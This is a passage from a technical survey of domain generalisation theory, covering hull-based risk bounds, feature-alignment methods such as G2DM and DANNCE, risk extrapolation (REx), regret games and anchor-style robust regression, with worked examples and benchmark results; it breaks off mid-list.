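The 2017 version of Blanchard and colleagues' work does define the space. It is the set of all distributions over input-label pairs, with the topology of weak convergence, where two distributions are close when bounded continuous functions have similar averages under both. The topology determines which sets of distributions count as events, and a probability distribution over environments assigns probabilities to these events. A simple example of such a distribution comes from drawing a number between 0 and 1 at random and using it as the proportion of sick patients at a clinic.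 *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression* (2023) gives the same construction of the space.

Bounds for a fixed predictor need even less. Eastwood and colleagues point out that the predictor's performance in each environment is a single number, its risk. A distribution over environments therefore gives a distribution over real numbers, however many dimensions the environments have.

The practical objection is harder to answer because real environments are seldom independent draws. Hospitals, for example, share funders and service providers, as Eastwood and colleagues note. They suggest making the independence assumption true by design, by choosing 100 US hospitals at random, labeling data from them, training a predictor and deploying it in all US hospitals. One hundred hospitals are too few for their theorem, but a developer could train on 81 and hold out 19. The 5% guarantee would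 then apply to a hospital drawn at random from the rest, but not to one that opens later or changes its scanners after the study.

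## Does making the training environments look alike tighten the bound?

A neural network that classifies images usually has an encoder, which turns an image into a list of features called a representation, and a classifier, which uses those features to label the image. Training can adjust the encoder until the features no longer show which environment an image came from. Researchers call this alignment. Alignment reduces the spread ε, a term in the hull bound of Albuquerque and colleagues, but it also changes the other terms.

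An encoder maps each environment to a distribution over features, and a mixture of environments to the same mixture of those distributions. Any event defined by the features is also an event defined by the inputs, so an encoder can't increase the total variation between two environments. Neither ε nor γ can therefore exceed its value for the raw inputs. But an encoder can discard information needed to predict the labels. The table shows this effect in the three-input example with target Q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), where a has label 0 and b and c have label 1.

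| Encoder | Spread ε | Hull distance γ | Ideal joint error λ | Lowest possible risk in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all inputs apart | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Merges b and c | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Merges a and c | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Merges a and b | 0 | 0.1 | At least 0.4 | 0.3 |

The best encoder merges b and c, which brings the target into the hull without losing accuracy but leaves the spread unchanged. The only encoder that aligns the training environments merges a and b, and it does the most harm because the labels depend on the difference between them. A learner could detect this harm from the training errors. But c never occurs in training, so the learner can't tell from the errors or the spread whether to merge c with b or with a.

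Reducing ε also doesn't tighten the version of the bound that uses the nearest mixture, because that version has no ε. The better argument for alignment is that it might reduce γ. If backgrounds vary between the training environments, an aligned encoder may learn to ignore backgrounds, including ones it has never seen. This works only if the target differs from the training environments in much the same way as they differ from each other.

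### How G2DM aligns environments

G2DM, the method of Albuquerque and colleagues, trains an encoder, a task classifier and one discriminator for each training environment. Each discriminator is a small network that judges whether features came from its own environment or from one of the others. Ten environments therefore need ten discriminators, while comparing every pair would take 45. Each training step has four parts:

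1. Draw a batch of labelled examples from every training environment and compute their features.
2. Adjust each discriminator to lower its loss.
3. Adjust the task classifier to lower its loss on the labels.
4. Adjust the encoder to lower the task loss and raise the discriminators' losses. The published settings put 80% of the weight on the task.

This kind of training is often unstable, so Albuquerque and colleagues pass the features through a random projection before each discriminator, which makes the environments harder to tell apart. In one experiment, training did not converge without the projection.

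They tested G2DM on PACS, the benchmark with four styles of image, and on VLCS and SEED, leaving out one environment at a time as the target. VLCS combines four collections of photographs. SEED contains brain recordings from 15 people, and the task is to classify a person's emotional state as positive, neutral or negative. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The image results come from AlexNet, an older network.

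| Benchmark | How they chose the final model | ERM | G2DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | Accuracy on the target | 74.92 | 75.92 |
| PACS | Accuracy on the target | 71.61 | 73.55 |
| PACS | Loss on held-out training-environment data | Not reported | 68.82 |
| PACS | Accuracy on held-out training-environment data | Not reported | 65.56 |
| SEED | Accuracy on the target | 56.82 | 60.26 |
| SEED | Accuracy on people held out from training | 51.98 | 55.77 |

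The gains on VLCS and PACS come from models selected with labelled target data, which domain generalisation does not allow. When models are selected without that data, G2DM loses five to eight points on PACS, several times its two-point advantage over ERM. Most of the loss is on sketches, where accuracy falls from about 65% to about 50%. ERM might fall just as far, but Albuquerque and colleagues do not report its accuracy when models are selected without target data. They also searched up to 200 combinations of settings for G2DM, while ERM used settings from an earlier paper.

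The SEED result is better evidence because the gain of nearly four points appears without any target data. G2DM also roughly matched the 55.87% reached by DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), an earlier alignment method that used unlabelled recordings from the target person. With a newer network, ResNet-18, the choice of selection rule mattered less on PACS, where G2DM reached about 81% without target data and 83% with it.

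Albuquerque and colleagues also checked whether G2DM had aligned the environments, by training new classifiers to distinguish pairs of environments using its features. For most pairs this was harder than with ERM features, except when photos were the target. The target also moved closer to most of the training environments, although the encoder had not been trained on it. This supports the hope that alignment can reduce γ, but it doesn't show that the features still carry the right label information.

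### Alignment can raise λ

Zhao and colleagues show that perfect alignment can make a solvable problem unsolvable. They use the earlier example, where training inputs lie between −1 and 0 and target inputs lie between 1 and 2. A predictor that outputs 1 only between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors in either environment, so λ is zero if H contains that predictor.

Now suppose the encoder adds 1 to the training inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs. Both sets of features are then uniform between 0 and 1, so every distance between their distributions is zero. But features above 1/2 have label 1 in training and label 0 in the target. Any predictor that gets a feature right in one environment gets it wrong in the other, so the two error rates always sum to 1. The encoder has raised λ from 0 to 1, and a predictor that is perfect in training is wrong on every target input.

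The bound still holds, but minimising only the terms that can be measured makes the result worse. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) attributes this to the form of the bound, in which the distance is a maximum over the classifiers in H and λ is a minimum over them. Discarding information can lower the distance but raise λ, as can choosing a smaller H.

### When class proportions differ

The example has the same share of each label in both environments. When the shares differ, Zhao and colleagues prove that alignment always has a cost. They measure distance with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. With logarithms to base 2 it lies between 0 and 1. The proof has three steps:

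1. The predictor computes its labels from the features, so the distributions of predicted labels in the two environments are no further apart than the distributions of features.
2. Within each environment, the distance between the predicted and true label distributions is at most the square root of the error rate.
3. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the true label distributions is at most the feature distance plus the square roots of the two error rates.

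If the features match exactly, the two error rates must therefore sum to at least half the squared distance between the label distributions.

Suppose 20% of patients are sick at one hospital and 80% at another. The squared Jensen–Shannon distance between the two label distributions is 0.278, so the error rates sum to at least 0.139. A more direct argument raises this lower bound to 0.6. With aligned features, a predictor flags the same share p of patients at both hospitals, so its error rate is at least |p − 0.2| at the first and at least |p − 0.8| at the second, and these sum to at least 0.6. If the features are only partly aligned, and the shares flagged can differ by up to D, the sum is at least 0.6 − D.

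*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that algorithms combining alignment with low training error are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. That is fair for exact alignment, but a small difference in class proportions adds only a small amount of error.

In domain generalisation, the harm is visible during training if the two hospitals are both training environments, because their labels are known. A learner can then give the classes equal weight within each environment before aligning the environments. In the three-input example, this makes P1 and P2 identical, with half the weight on a and half on b, so the encoder has no difference to remove. An unseen target can't be reweighted this way because its labels are unknown. If all the training hospitals have 20% sick patients and the target has 80%, a predictor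 that is accurate at all of them must produce target and training feature distributions at least 0.6 apart, so a small γ in feature space would mean that the predictor is inaccurate for at least one hospital.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on handwritten digits and house numbers, using unlabelled images from the target. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined while training accuracy kept rising. The class proportions in these datasets differ, so the decline fits the theorem. It could also come from the kind of label reversal in the previous example, which can happen even when the proportions are equal.

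### The reference set shrinks

Sicilia and colleagues raise a different concern. Their bound replaces the hull with an intersection of balls that shrink as alignment reduces the spread, so the intersection may no longer contain the distribution that was closest to the target. They also prove, under smoothness assumptions, that a small enough training step always reduces a stand-in for the distance between two environments.

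In the three-input example, Q lies in the original intersection, so its distance from that set is zero. After the encoder merges a and b, the two training environments become one point and Q is 0.1 away from it. The distance has grown, as Sicilia and colleagues warn, but the spread has fallen from 0.3 to 0, so the sum of the two terms has dropped from 0.3 to 0.1. The damage in this example comes from λ, which Sicilia and colleagues assume stays small. The growth in distance is a real concern, but λ seems the more serious problem.

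Variety among training environments appears to help in practice. Albuquerque and colleagues tested G2DM on LabelMe, one of the four VLCS collections, and found that removing any one of the three training collections lowered accuracy by two to three points.

Sicilia and colleagues' remedy, DANNCE, adds variety during alignment. It changes half of the training images, each in five small steps that make its environment easier for the discriminator to recognise, while a penalty keeps the predicted class stable. Ordinary alignment then continues on the altered and unaltered images together. The name refers to "cooperative examples", because the changes help the discriminator, whereas the encoder's updates work against it.

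The table compares average accuracy in per cent. Office-Home has 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles. Sicilia and colleagues chose their settings by holding out training environments and always used the model from the last round of training, so no target data influenced these results.

| Benchmark and network | ERM | DANN | DANNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, AlexNet | 71.9 | 74.5 | 75.1 |
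| PACS, ResNet-18 | 78.7 | 80.8 | 81.7 |
| Office-Home, ResNet-18 | 65.3 | 65.6 | 65.8 |

Alignment alone gives gains of two to three points on PACS, which is stronger evidence for alignment than G2DM's PACS results. The extra variety adds less than one point in each case, and each figure is an average of only three runs. Neither step makes much difference on Office-Home.

The theory behind DANNCE also doesn't show that the bound tightens. Sicilia and colleagues give a condition under which the altered environments have a larger intersection that contains the old one, so the target's distance from it can't increase. But the condition requires a larger spread, which is also a term in the bound, so the sum of the distance and the spread may rise or fall.

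### How much alignment to use

Phung, Le and colleagues (2021), in *On Learning Domain-Invariant Representations for Transfer Learning with Multiple Sources*, compare two kinds of representation. A "general" representation only minimises the weighted training loss, which in domain generalisation amounts to ERM. A "compressed" one must also give every training environment the same distribution of features. They argue that general representations spread the classes further apart and so may cover more target environments, while compressed ones make the classifier easier to learn from a limited sample.

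Their bound is the sum of three terms. The first is the weighted training loss, and the second is the difference between the labelling rules of the target and the training environments, measured on the raw inputs. The third is proportional to the Hellinger distance between the features of the target and those of the training mixture. Hellinger distance is another measure of how much two distributions overlap. The bound is attractive because the label term doesn't depend on the encoder, so alignment cannot raise it.

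As stated, though, the bound is false. Suppose the training environments produce only the input a, the target produces only the input b, and a shared rule labels a as 0 and b as 1. The encoder maps both inputs to the same feature, and the predictor always outputs 0. The training loss is zero, the labelling rules agree and the features match, so the bound is zero, but the predictor is wrong on every target input. When an encoder merges inputs, the label of a feature depends on which inputs an environment produces, even under a shared labelling rule. A valid bound that measures distance on features must account for this effect, which brings back a term that depends on the encoder.

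The second main theorem of Phung and colleagues contradicts the first in this example. It extends the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues to several training environments and any number of classes. If the label distributions of the target and the training mixture differ, the training loss, the target loss and the feature distance can't all be small. The theorem correctly rules out zero target loss in the example, and it leads Phung and colleagues to recommend moderate alignment.

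One experiment tested this on coloured digits with two classes. In the training environments, the colour matches the label in 60% to 100% of images, with the share drawn at random for each environment. It matches in 70% of images in one target environment and 5% in the other. On the 70% target, moderate alignment raised accuracy and heavy alignment lowered it. On the 5% target, accuracy was highest with no alignment, but still at most about 40%, which is worse than guessing.

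These environments differ only in the share of images whose colour matches the label, so each is a mixture of a fully matching and a fully mismatching distribution. The 70% target is therefore an exact mixture of the training environments if at least one of them has a share of 70% or less, which is likely. Its risk is then a weighted average of the training risks. This fits the finding that accuracy on held-out data from the training environments rose and fell with target accuracy. Alignment seems to have helped by improving the predictor within the training environments, which can explain the gain without a reduction in ε. The 5% target is at least 0.55 from the hull in total variation, so the hull bounds guarantee very little there.

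### Separating three kinds of feature

The hull bound seems to give conflicting advice. Alignment makes the environments more similar, which reduces ε, while data augmentation makes them more varied, which may reduce γ. In a paper published in April 2026, Wang and colleagues argue that the two are compatible because they act on different features. They divide features into three kinds:

- Invariant features have the same distribution in every training environment and every possible target.
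- Spurious invariant features have the same distribution in every training environment but a different one in some target. If all the cats in training are black and all the dogs are white, coat colour can be such a feature.
- Variant features have different distributions in different training environments.

Their bound on the target risk has five terms:

1. The weighted average of the training risks.
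2. The distance from the target to a reference set like the one used by Sicilia and colleagues, measured only on variant features.
3. The spread between training environments, also measured only on variant features.
4. A term for spurious invariant features, which grows with the predictor's output on them and with how far their distribution shifts in the target.
5. The mismatch between labelling rules.

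In this account, perfect alignment removes the second and third terms because it leaves no variant features. Augmentation can reduce the fourth term by turning spurious invariant features into variant ones. For instance, adding an artificial environment with white cats would make coat colour vary, and alignment could then remove that feature.

The accounting overstates the benefit of alignment. Suppose an encoder makes background texture look the same in all training environments, but the target's texture still looks different after encoding. The texture is still harmful, but the definitions now class it as a spurious invariant feature instead of a variant one, so its contribution to the bound moves from the second and third terms to the fourth.

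A more basic problem is that the definitions compare each feature's distribution separately. Wang and colleagues illustrate their theory with images of circles and squares in equal numbers, where the label is the shape. In training, every circle is blue and every square is red, while in the target the colours are reversed. They call colour a spurious invariant feature. But half of the images are blue in every environment, including the target, so colour is invariant by their own definition.

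This makes the bound fail. If we leave out background texture, the example's third feature, a predictor that relies on colour makes no errors in training. There are also no variant or spurious invariant features, and one labelling rule covers all environments. All five terms of the bound are then zero, but the predictor is wrong on every target image. The proof fails where it replaces differences between joint distributions with differences between the distributions of separate features. It also assumes that the network's final activation function is convex, but the usual sigmoid isn't convex.

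One could repair the definition by requiring the invariant features to have the same joint distribution everywhere. The division into three kinds would then no longer be unique, because either shape or colour could count as invariant, but not both together. Choosing between them requires the labels. If augmentation added red circles and blue squares to the training data, a predictor that relies on colour would make errors on them, so ordinary training would already discourage it. Combining augmentation with alignment may still be good advice, but it doesn't follow from this bound.

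The theory also assumes that invariant features completely determine the label, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. With a shared labelling rule and the repaired definition, this assumption means that every environment has the same class proportions. The theory therefore doesn't cover the cases where Zhao and colleagues prove that alignment must cause errors.

### Experiments on combining the two

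Wang and colleagues created extra environments with MixStyle, which works inside the network to blend the style statistics of images from different environments. They count each combination of environments as a new one, so three training environments can become four or six. On all three benchmarks, average target accuracy rose with the number of environments, though only slightly on Office-Home.

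| Benchmark | Three environments | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits-DG (four digit collections) | 62.29 | 71.91 | 78.11 |
| PACS | 75.14 | 76.95 | 79.33 |
| Office-Home | 61.91 | 62.01 | 62.76 |

They then compared MixStyle, alignment by Wasserstein distance, both together, and neither. For each, they measured the gap as target error minus average training error. On seven of the twelve targets, the gap was smallest with both methods and largest with neither, and an eighth target mostly followed the same order. However, a method can shrink this gap by raising training error, without reducing target error.

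On two of the other four targets, the methods that used only one technique or neither gave almost identical results. On art paintings, alignment alone did no better than plain training. On photos, alignment increased both the training error and the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the alignment removed information the classifier needed.

Photos are also an exception in the other two PACS studies with AlexNet. G2DM lowered accuracy on photos from 90.0% to 88.1%, and the DANN of Sicilia and colleagues lowered it from 89.3% to 88.3%. On sketches, the two methods gained about five and six points, although the G2DM figure depends on selection with target data. Both studies started from networks pretrained on a large collection of photographs. A likely explanation for the drop on photos is that these networks begin with features well suited to photos, and aligning paintings, cartoons and sketches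 removes some of the detail that makes those features useful.

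## Can a guarantee reach beyond mixtures?

In the three-input example, the mixtures of P1 and P2 form a line segment, and the simplest way to reach further is to extend the line past its ends. The points on the extended line are affine combinations of P1 and P2, whose weights sum to one, as in a mixture, but can be negative. For instance, 2P2 − P1 = (0.3, 0.7, 0) is a valid probability distribution outside the hull. The predictor h, which always outputs 0, has risk 0.7 there. We can also calculate this from the training risks, as 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7, because the identity for mixtures also holds for negative weights.

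However, the line soon leaves the set of valid distributions. The combination 4P2 − 3P1 = (−0.3, 1.3, 0) assigns a negative probability to input a and gives h a "risk" of 1.3, which is impossible for an error rate. In this example, the combinations are valid distributions only when the weight on P1 is between −2 and 4/3. None of them assigns any probability to c, so the extension does not reach the target (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

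### Training against affine combinations

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues propose minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx), which minimises the largest risk over affine combinations whose weights are all at least −s. The user chooses s. To find the worst combination for a given predictor, write each training risk as the largest one minus a gap. The combined risk is then the largest risk minus the weighted sum of the gaps. It is highest when every environment except the worst has weight −s, which leaves 1 + (k − 1)s for the worst. The objective is therefore

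(1 + ks) × (largest risk) − s × (sum of all k risks).

For h and s = 1, this is 3 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.7, the risk in 2P2 − P1. The same quantity can be written as

average risk + (1 + ks) × (largest risk − average risk).

Setting s = 0 gives Group DRO, and s = −1/k forces all the weights to be equal, which gives ERM on equal amounts of data. As s grows, the gap between the largest and average risks dominates the objective, and training favours predictors with equal risks across the training environments.

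This can mean preferring a predictor that is worse in every training environment. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with the task of telling low digits from high ones in coloured images. Colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. Predicting from shape is at most 75% accurate in all three environments, because some labels are wrong.

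| Predictor | Risk, 80% environment | Risk, 90% environment | Objective, s = 0 | Objective, s = 1 | Risk in test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Shape only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

ERM and Group DRO both choose colour, while MM-REx chooses shape once s exceeds 0.5. The test environment is an exact affine combination of the training environments, with weights 8 and −7, so the colour predictor's risk there is 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.9.

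A single limit on the weights can allow very different amounts of change in different features. In another example from the paper, four training environments have two independent yes-or-no features. The first is present in 40% or 60% of cases and the second in 10% or 90%, and the four environments cover every combination. With s = 1/2, the frequency of the first feature can rise to 80%, which is plausible, but the frequency of the second can rise to 170%, which is impossible. A user who raises s to protect against larger changes in the first feature also protects against impossible changes in the second.

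### Why equal risks help

If every training risk equals r, every affine combination of the training environments also has risk r, because the weights sum to one. The guarantee then covers any real environment on the line, plane or higher-dimensional surface through the training environments, however far it is from their convex hull. Krueger and colleagues describe equalizing the training risks as flattening the risk plane.

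Exact equality is unlikely in practice, and large weights magnify small errors. For a single environment, 738 labelled examples were enough to measure a risk to within 0.05. For a combination with weights 8 and −7, the same precision takes 8² + 7² = 113 times as many examples from each environment, or about 83,000.

Krueger and colleagues usually replace MM-REx with V-REx, a simpler objective that adds a multiple of the training risks' variance to their sum. The variance is half the average squared difference between pairs of risks, so it penalises all inequalities, not only the gap between the worst environment and the average. V-REx also gives smoother gradients, which they suggest explains its better results in their experiments. A measured variance V still bounds the risk for affine combinations. The largest of k numbers exceeds their average by at most √((k − 1)V), so the worst risk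 over these combinations is at most the average training risk plus (1 + ks)√((k − 1)V), with equality when there are two environments.

On coloured digits, the two forms of REx gave up training accuracy for a large gain in test accuracy.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
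| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

Some of these results depend on tuning with test data. The penalty also has to become strong after the network has learned useful features but before it memorises the training images. Once it has memorised them, all the training risks are close to zero, so their variance is too, and the penalty has no effect even if the network relies on colour. When Krueger and colleagues selected models using only training-environment data in the DomainBed benchmark suite, V-REx came within one percentage point of ERM on all four datasets they tried, including coloured digits.

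### Causes, effects and unequal noise

With stronger assumptions, equal risks can protect against changes of any size. Suppose the label is a linear function of some of the inputs plus noise, all its causes are among the inputs, and an environment can change the inputs but not how the label depends on them. Krueger and colleagues prove that if the training environments include three interventions on every input, each fixing it at a different value, then only the causal coefficients give equal squared errors in all of them. If a predictor has the wrong coefficient on the fixed input, its squared error is a quadratic function of the fixed value. A quadratic takes any given value at most twice, so the error cannot be the same at all three fixed values. With ten inputs, this requires 30 interventional environments.

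The result also requires the label noise to be the same everywhere. Suppose X1 causes the label Y, and Y causes X2:

- X1 has variance 1.
- Y is X1 plus noise, with variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other.
- X2 is Y plus noise, with variance 9 in both.

Predicting Y = X1 gives squared errors of 1 and 4 in the two environments, while predicting Y = X2 gives 9 in both. A learner that requires equal risks picks X2, although its error is larger in both environments. X2 would be better only in a target where the label noise had a variance above 9.

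The negative reward that Freni and colleagues consider would solve the problem in this example. It subtracts the error of always predicting 0, which is 2 in the first environment and 5 in the second, so X1 scores −1 in both. But when Krueger and colleagues tried the same correction in simulations, it did not fix the failure and made results worse on tasks with equal noise. The correction removes all differences in label variance, including those that come from the inputs rather than from noise.

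### A repeated game with new environments

For any fixed predictor, the worst affine combination is at a corner of the permitted set, just as the worst mixture is a training environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that a single choice by an adversary cannot reveal whether extrapolation is harder than interpolation. Their repeated game lasts T rounds, each with three steps:

1. The learner picks parameters θ for its predictor.
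2. The adversary picks weights on the training environments.
3. The learner incurs its risk in that combination and sees what the risk would have been for every other θ.

Regret is again the learner's total risk minus that of the best single θ in hindsight. If regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

Suppose there are no inputs, and the label is always 0 in one environment and always 1 in the other. The learner predicts a number θ under squared loss. In a mixture where a share z of labels are 1, the risk is (θ − z)² + z(1 − z). The second term doesn't depend on θ, so it cancels out of the regret. ERM predicts the average of the shares seen so far. Round t adds exactly (θ − z)²/t to its regret, because including the new share moves the average by only 1/t of the difference between them.

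Since θ and z both lie between 0 and 1, ERM's regret is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which grows like log T. This bound is about 5.2 after 100 rounds and 9.8 after 10,000 rounds, when the average regret is less than 0.001 per round. An adversary that always plays the environment farther from θ makes every miss at least 1/2, so it can force regret of at least a quarter of that sum.

To prove that no other learner can improve on this rate, Rosenfeld and colleagues give the adversary two responses in round t:

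- If θ is far from ERM's choice, the adversary plays the average of all the previous mixtures. This average is itself a mixture, and ERM's choice is optimal for it, so the learner loses by having moved away.
- If θ is close to ERM's choice, the adversary plays a mixture whose risk changes steeply there. The best θ in hindsight can then shift to take advantage of the slope.

Either response adds regret of order 1/t in round t, so total regret grows like log T. The constant depends on how much the best θ varies across environments, not on how many environments there are. If the same θ is best in all of them, the lower bound is zero.

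The upper bound holds for an adversary that can choose any strongly convex risk, so restricting the adversary to mixtures does not improve the rate. A strongly convex risk curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola in every direction. The squared error of a linear predictor is strongly convex if the inputs vary in every direction. The assumption excludes 0–1 loss and absolute loss. It also excludes deep networks, which are the usual predictors in domain generalisation.

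### What negative weights do to the game

Now let the adversary use affine combinations with weights of at least −1. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear regret if the adversary sees each θ before choosing. They use two environments, with risks

f1 = θ² and f2 = θ⁴ + θ²/2.

f1 and f2 are both convex, but 2f1 − f2 = 1.5θ² − θ⁴ is not. It is non-negative when θ is between −1 and 1, and falls without limit as θ moves further from zero.

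If the learner picks θ between −1 and 1, the adversary plays this combination, and the learner's loss is at least 0. Otherwise the adversary plays f1, and the loss is at least 1. If the adversary plays f1 in at least half of the T rounds, the learner's total loss is at least T/2, while θ = 0 would have had a total loss of 0. If the adversary plays the combination in more than half the rounds, θ = 2 would have had a loss of −10 in each of those rounds and 4 in each of the others, for a total below −3T. The regret is at least T/2 in both cases.

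An adversary that commits to all its choices in advance is weaker, but Rosenfeld and colleagues show that sublinear regret against it is NP-hard to achieve, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee it unless P = NP. Their proof encodes the problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no two directly connected. A known formula equates 1 divided by the size of that set with the minimum of a quadratic function of weights on the points. In a chain of three points, for example, the largest set consists of the two ends, and putting half the weight on each gives 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Two strongly convex risks can be chosen so that one affine combination of them is this quadratic. If the adversary plays that combination in every round, a learner with sublinear regret must come close to the minimum, which reveals the size of the set to within a factor of two, and even that approximation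 is NP-hard.

Even with unlimited computation, the regret is at least of order √T. To prove this, Rosenfeld and colleagues start from the known √T lower bound for combining expert forecasts. They add a squared term to the loss to make it strongly convex, and let a second environment consist of the squared term alone. The adversary then puts negative weight on the second environment, which cancels the squared term and restores the original problem. A version of ERM with random noise in its objective achieves the √T rate if it can solve the difficult minimisation in each round. Ignoring constants, regret after 10,000 rounds is about 9 for mixtures and 100 for affine combinations. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that this gap might disappear for losses that are convex but not strongly convex.

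These results depend on negative probabilities. In the first proof, θ = 2 scores −10 per round, but a squared error cannot be negative. The game assumes that the loss on every example is strongly convex in θ. The risk in a real environment averages those losses with non-negative probabilities, so it is strongly convex too. The log T upper bound for ERM therefore applies to any sequence of real environments whose risks have bounded slopes, including environments outside the hull. The theorems show that the set of bounded affine combinations is hard to guard against, but they do not show this for real environments outside the hull. Rosenfeld and colleagues doubt that reweighting the training environments is a good general model of extrapolation.

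Low regret against real environments is also a modest guarantee, because the best fixed predictor may have high risk in many of them.

### Larger shifts of a familiar kind

Extrapolation has a clearer meaning in a linear model, because a target environment can shift the inputs in the same direction as the training environments did, but further. Anchor regression (Rothenhäusler et al., 2021) represents such shifts with recorded variables called anchors. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo et al., 2026) describes a version whose only anchor indicates which of two environments an example came from.

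A residual is a label minus its prediction. Suppose the two environments supply equal amounts of data and the average residual is d in one and −d in the other, with variance v within each. The pooled squared error is v + d². Anchor regression instead minimises v + ρd², where the user chooses ρ. Setting ρ = 1 gives ordinary least squares, and a very large ρ forces the average residuals to be equal.

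The objective is also a worst-case risk. Suppose the mechanism is linear, its coefficients and noise stay fixed, and a target shifts the variables' averages from the training midpoint by up to √ρ times as much as the training environments do. The average residual then has magnitude at most √ρ × d, so the risk is at most v + ρd². For example, a predictor with d = 1 and v = 4 has a lower pooled error than one with d = 0.5 and v = 6 (5 against 6.25). But if the shift can be three times as large as in training, ρ is 9 and their worst-case errors are 13 and 8.25.

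With an environment indicator as the anchor, the penalty responds only to differences in averages. Suppose a laboratory predicts the activity Y of one gene from the activity X of another. An unmeasured cell state H, with mean 0 and variance 1, affects both:

X = H + A and Y = X + H.

Here A is an independent disturbance with mean 0. It is absent in the first training environment and has variance 3 in the second. All averages are zero in both environments, so this version of anchor regression gives the same answer as least squares for every ρ. But the relationship between X and Y changes from exactly Y = 2X in the first environment to a best coefficient close to 1 when disturbances are very large.

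If the predictor is θX, its squared error is

(1 − θ)² × (1 + variance of A) + 2(1 − θ) + 1.

The error rises linearly with the variance of A, which makes extrapolation simple. A target with variance 15 has the same risk as the affine combination with weight 5 on the second environment and −4 on the first. That combination is not a probability distribution, since it gives negative probability to pairs with Y = 2X, but it has the same second moments as the target (the averages of X², XY and Y²). These moments determine the squared error of every linear predictor without an intercept.

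### A closed form for the worst risk

Berarducci and colleagues use second moments to define a set of permitted targets around two training environments. It starts from the average of the two environments' second moments and allows an increase of up to ρ/2 times the difference between them. A change in any direction counts as an increase, whichever environment has the larger value. The worst risk over the set is

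average training risk + (ρ/2) × (θ − θ*)ᵀG(θ − θ*).

Here θ is the vector of coefficients, and G is the matrix of differences in the inputs' second moments, with any negative eigenvalues made positive. At θ*, a small change in the coefficients has the same effect on both training risks.

The risk is the average square of Y − θᵀX, so the limit on second moments also limits the risk. A normal distribution with the largest permitted second moments reaches this bound on the risk, so the bound is exact. The bound requires linear predictors, squared error and finite second moments, but not a linear mechanism or a causal model. The set restricts the labels as well as the inputs, so a user has to assume that the target's labels also satisfy the restriction.

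In the gene example, G = 3 and θ* = 1, and the set allows the variance of A to rise to 1.5 + 1.5ρ. The table shows the errors of four choices of θ.

| θ | Selected by | No disturbance | Variance 3 | Variance 15 | Variance 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | ERM | 0.36 | 0.84 | 2.76 | 16.20 |
| 1.25 | Group DRO; ρ = 1 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 6.75 |
| 1.0625 | ρ = 9; MM-REx with s = 4 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.27 |
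| 1 | Limit of large ρ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

MM-REx agrees with the closed form here because the two training risks are equal at θ*. Now suppose the second environment also has independent label noise with variance 2, which raises every error there by 2. At θ = 1 the training risks are 1 and 3, but the formula gives a worst risk of 2 for every ρ, which is below the second environment's risk of 3. The set therefore excludes that environment no matter how large ρ is, although Berarducci and colleagues describe the sets as surrounding both.

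The bound fails because the penalty omits the difference between the training risks at θ*. Adding the size of this difference to the quadratic term repairs the bound, and when ρ is at least 1, the enlarged set contains both training environments. The added term does not depend on θ, so unequal noise of this type changes the guarantee but not the optimal predictor. REx, in contrast, would change θ to balance the noise.

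In this example, the limit of large ρ is the causal coefficient, but this is not always true. Berarducci and colleagues prove that the limit equals the causal coefficients if three conditions hold: the average label given its causes follows the same linear rule in every environment, the average product of each input with the causal residual is the same in every environment, and the environments differ in every input direction. When they simulated a disturbance that acted directly on the label, the limit was (0.44, −0.92) instead of the causal coefficients (1, 0), though it still gave stable predictions for changes like those in training. In another simulation, which met the conditions, their method approached the causal coefficients. Anchor regression did not, because equating two average residuals imposes only one constraint on two coefficients.

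They also tested the method on measurements of gene activity in human retinal cells, predicting one gene from nine others. The training environments were 11,485 untreated cells and 1,120 cells in which researchers had altered one of four predictor genes. The targets were 417 other genetic interventions. With all the training data, least squares had the lower error in about 75% of the targets, usually by a small margin, while the robust method won by larger margins in a few. That is reasonable for a method that guards against bad cases. But by their approximate classification, only 198 targets were inside the set for the chosen ρ, so the guarantee did not cover the other 219.

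With only 100 cells from each training environment, the robust method had the lower error in 77% of the targets. The theorem does not account for this reversal, because it concerns true second moments and does not depend on sample size. Berarducci and colleagues attribute the reversal to least squares being less precise on small samples.

### Matching gradients instead of risks

In *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, Bellot and van der Schaar (2022) apply a similar idea to neural networks. They minimise the average loss plus a multiple of the variance across environments of the loss gradient with respect to the final predictor's parameters. Like Berarducci and colleagues, they consider unmeasured factors such as H, which can make the causal predictor's risk differ between environments.

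Their theorem bounds the largest squared error over affine combinations with weights of at least −s. It starts from the second form of the MM-REx objective, the average risk plus (1 + ks) times the gap between the largest risk and the average. When all parameters are zero the prediction is zero, so the gap depends only on differences in the average of Y². As the parameters move away from zero, the gap can change only as fast as the environments' gradients differ. The bound therefore has three terms:

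1. The average training risk.
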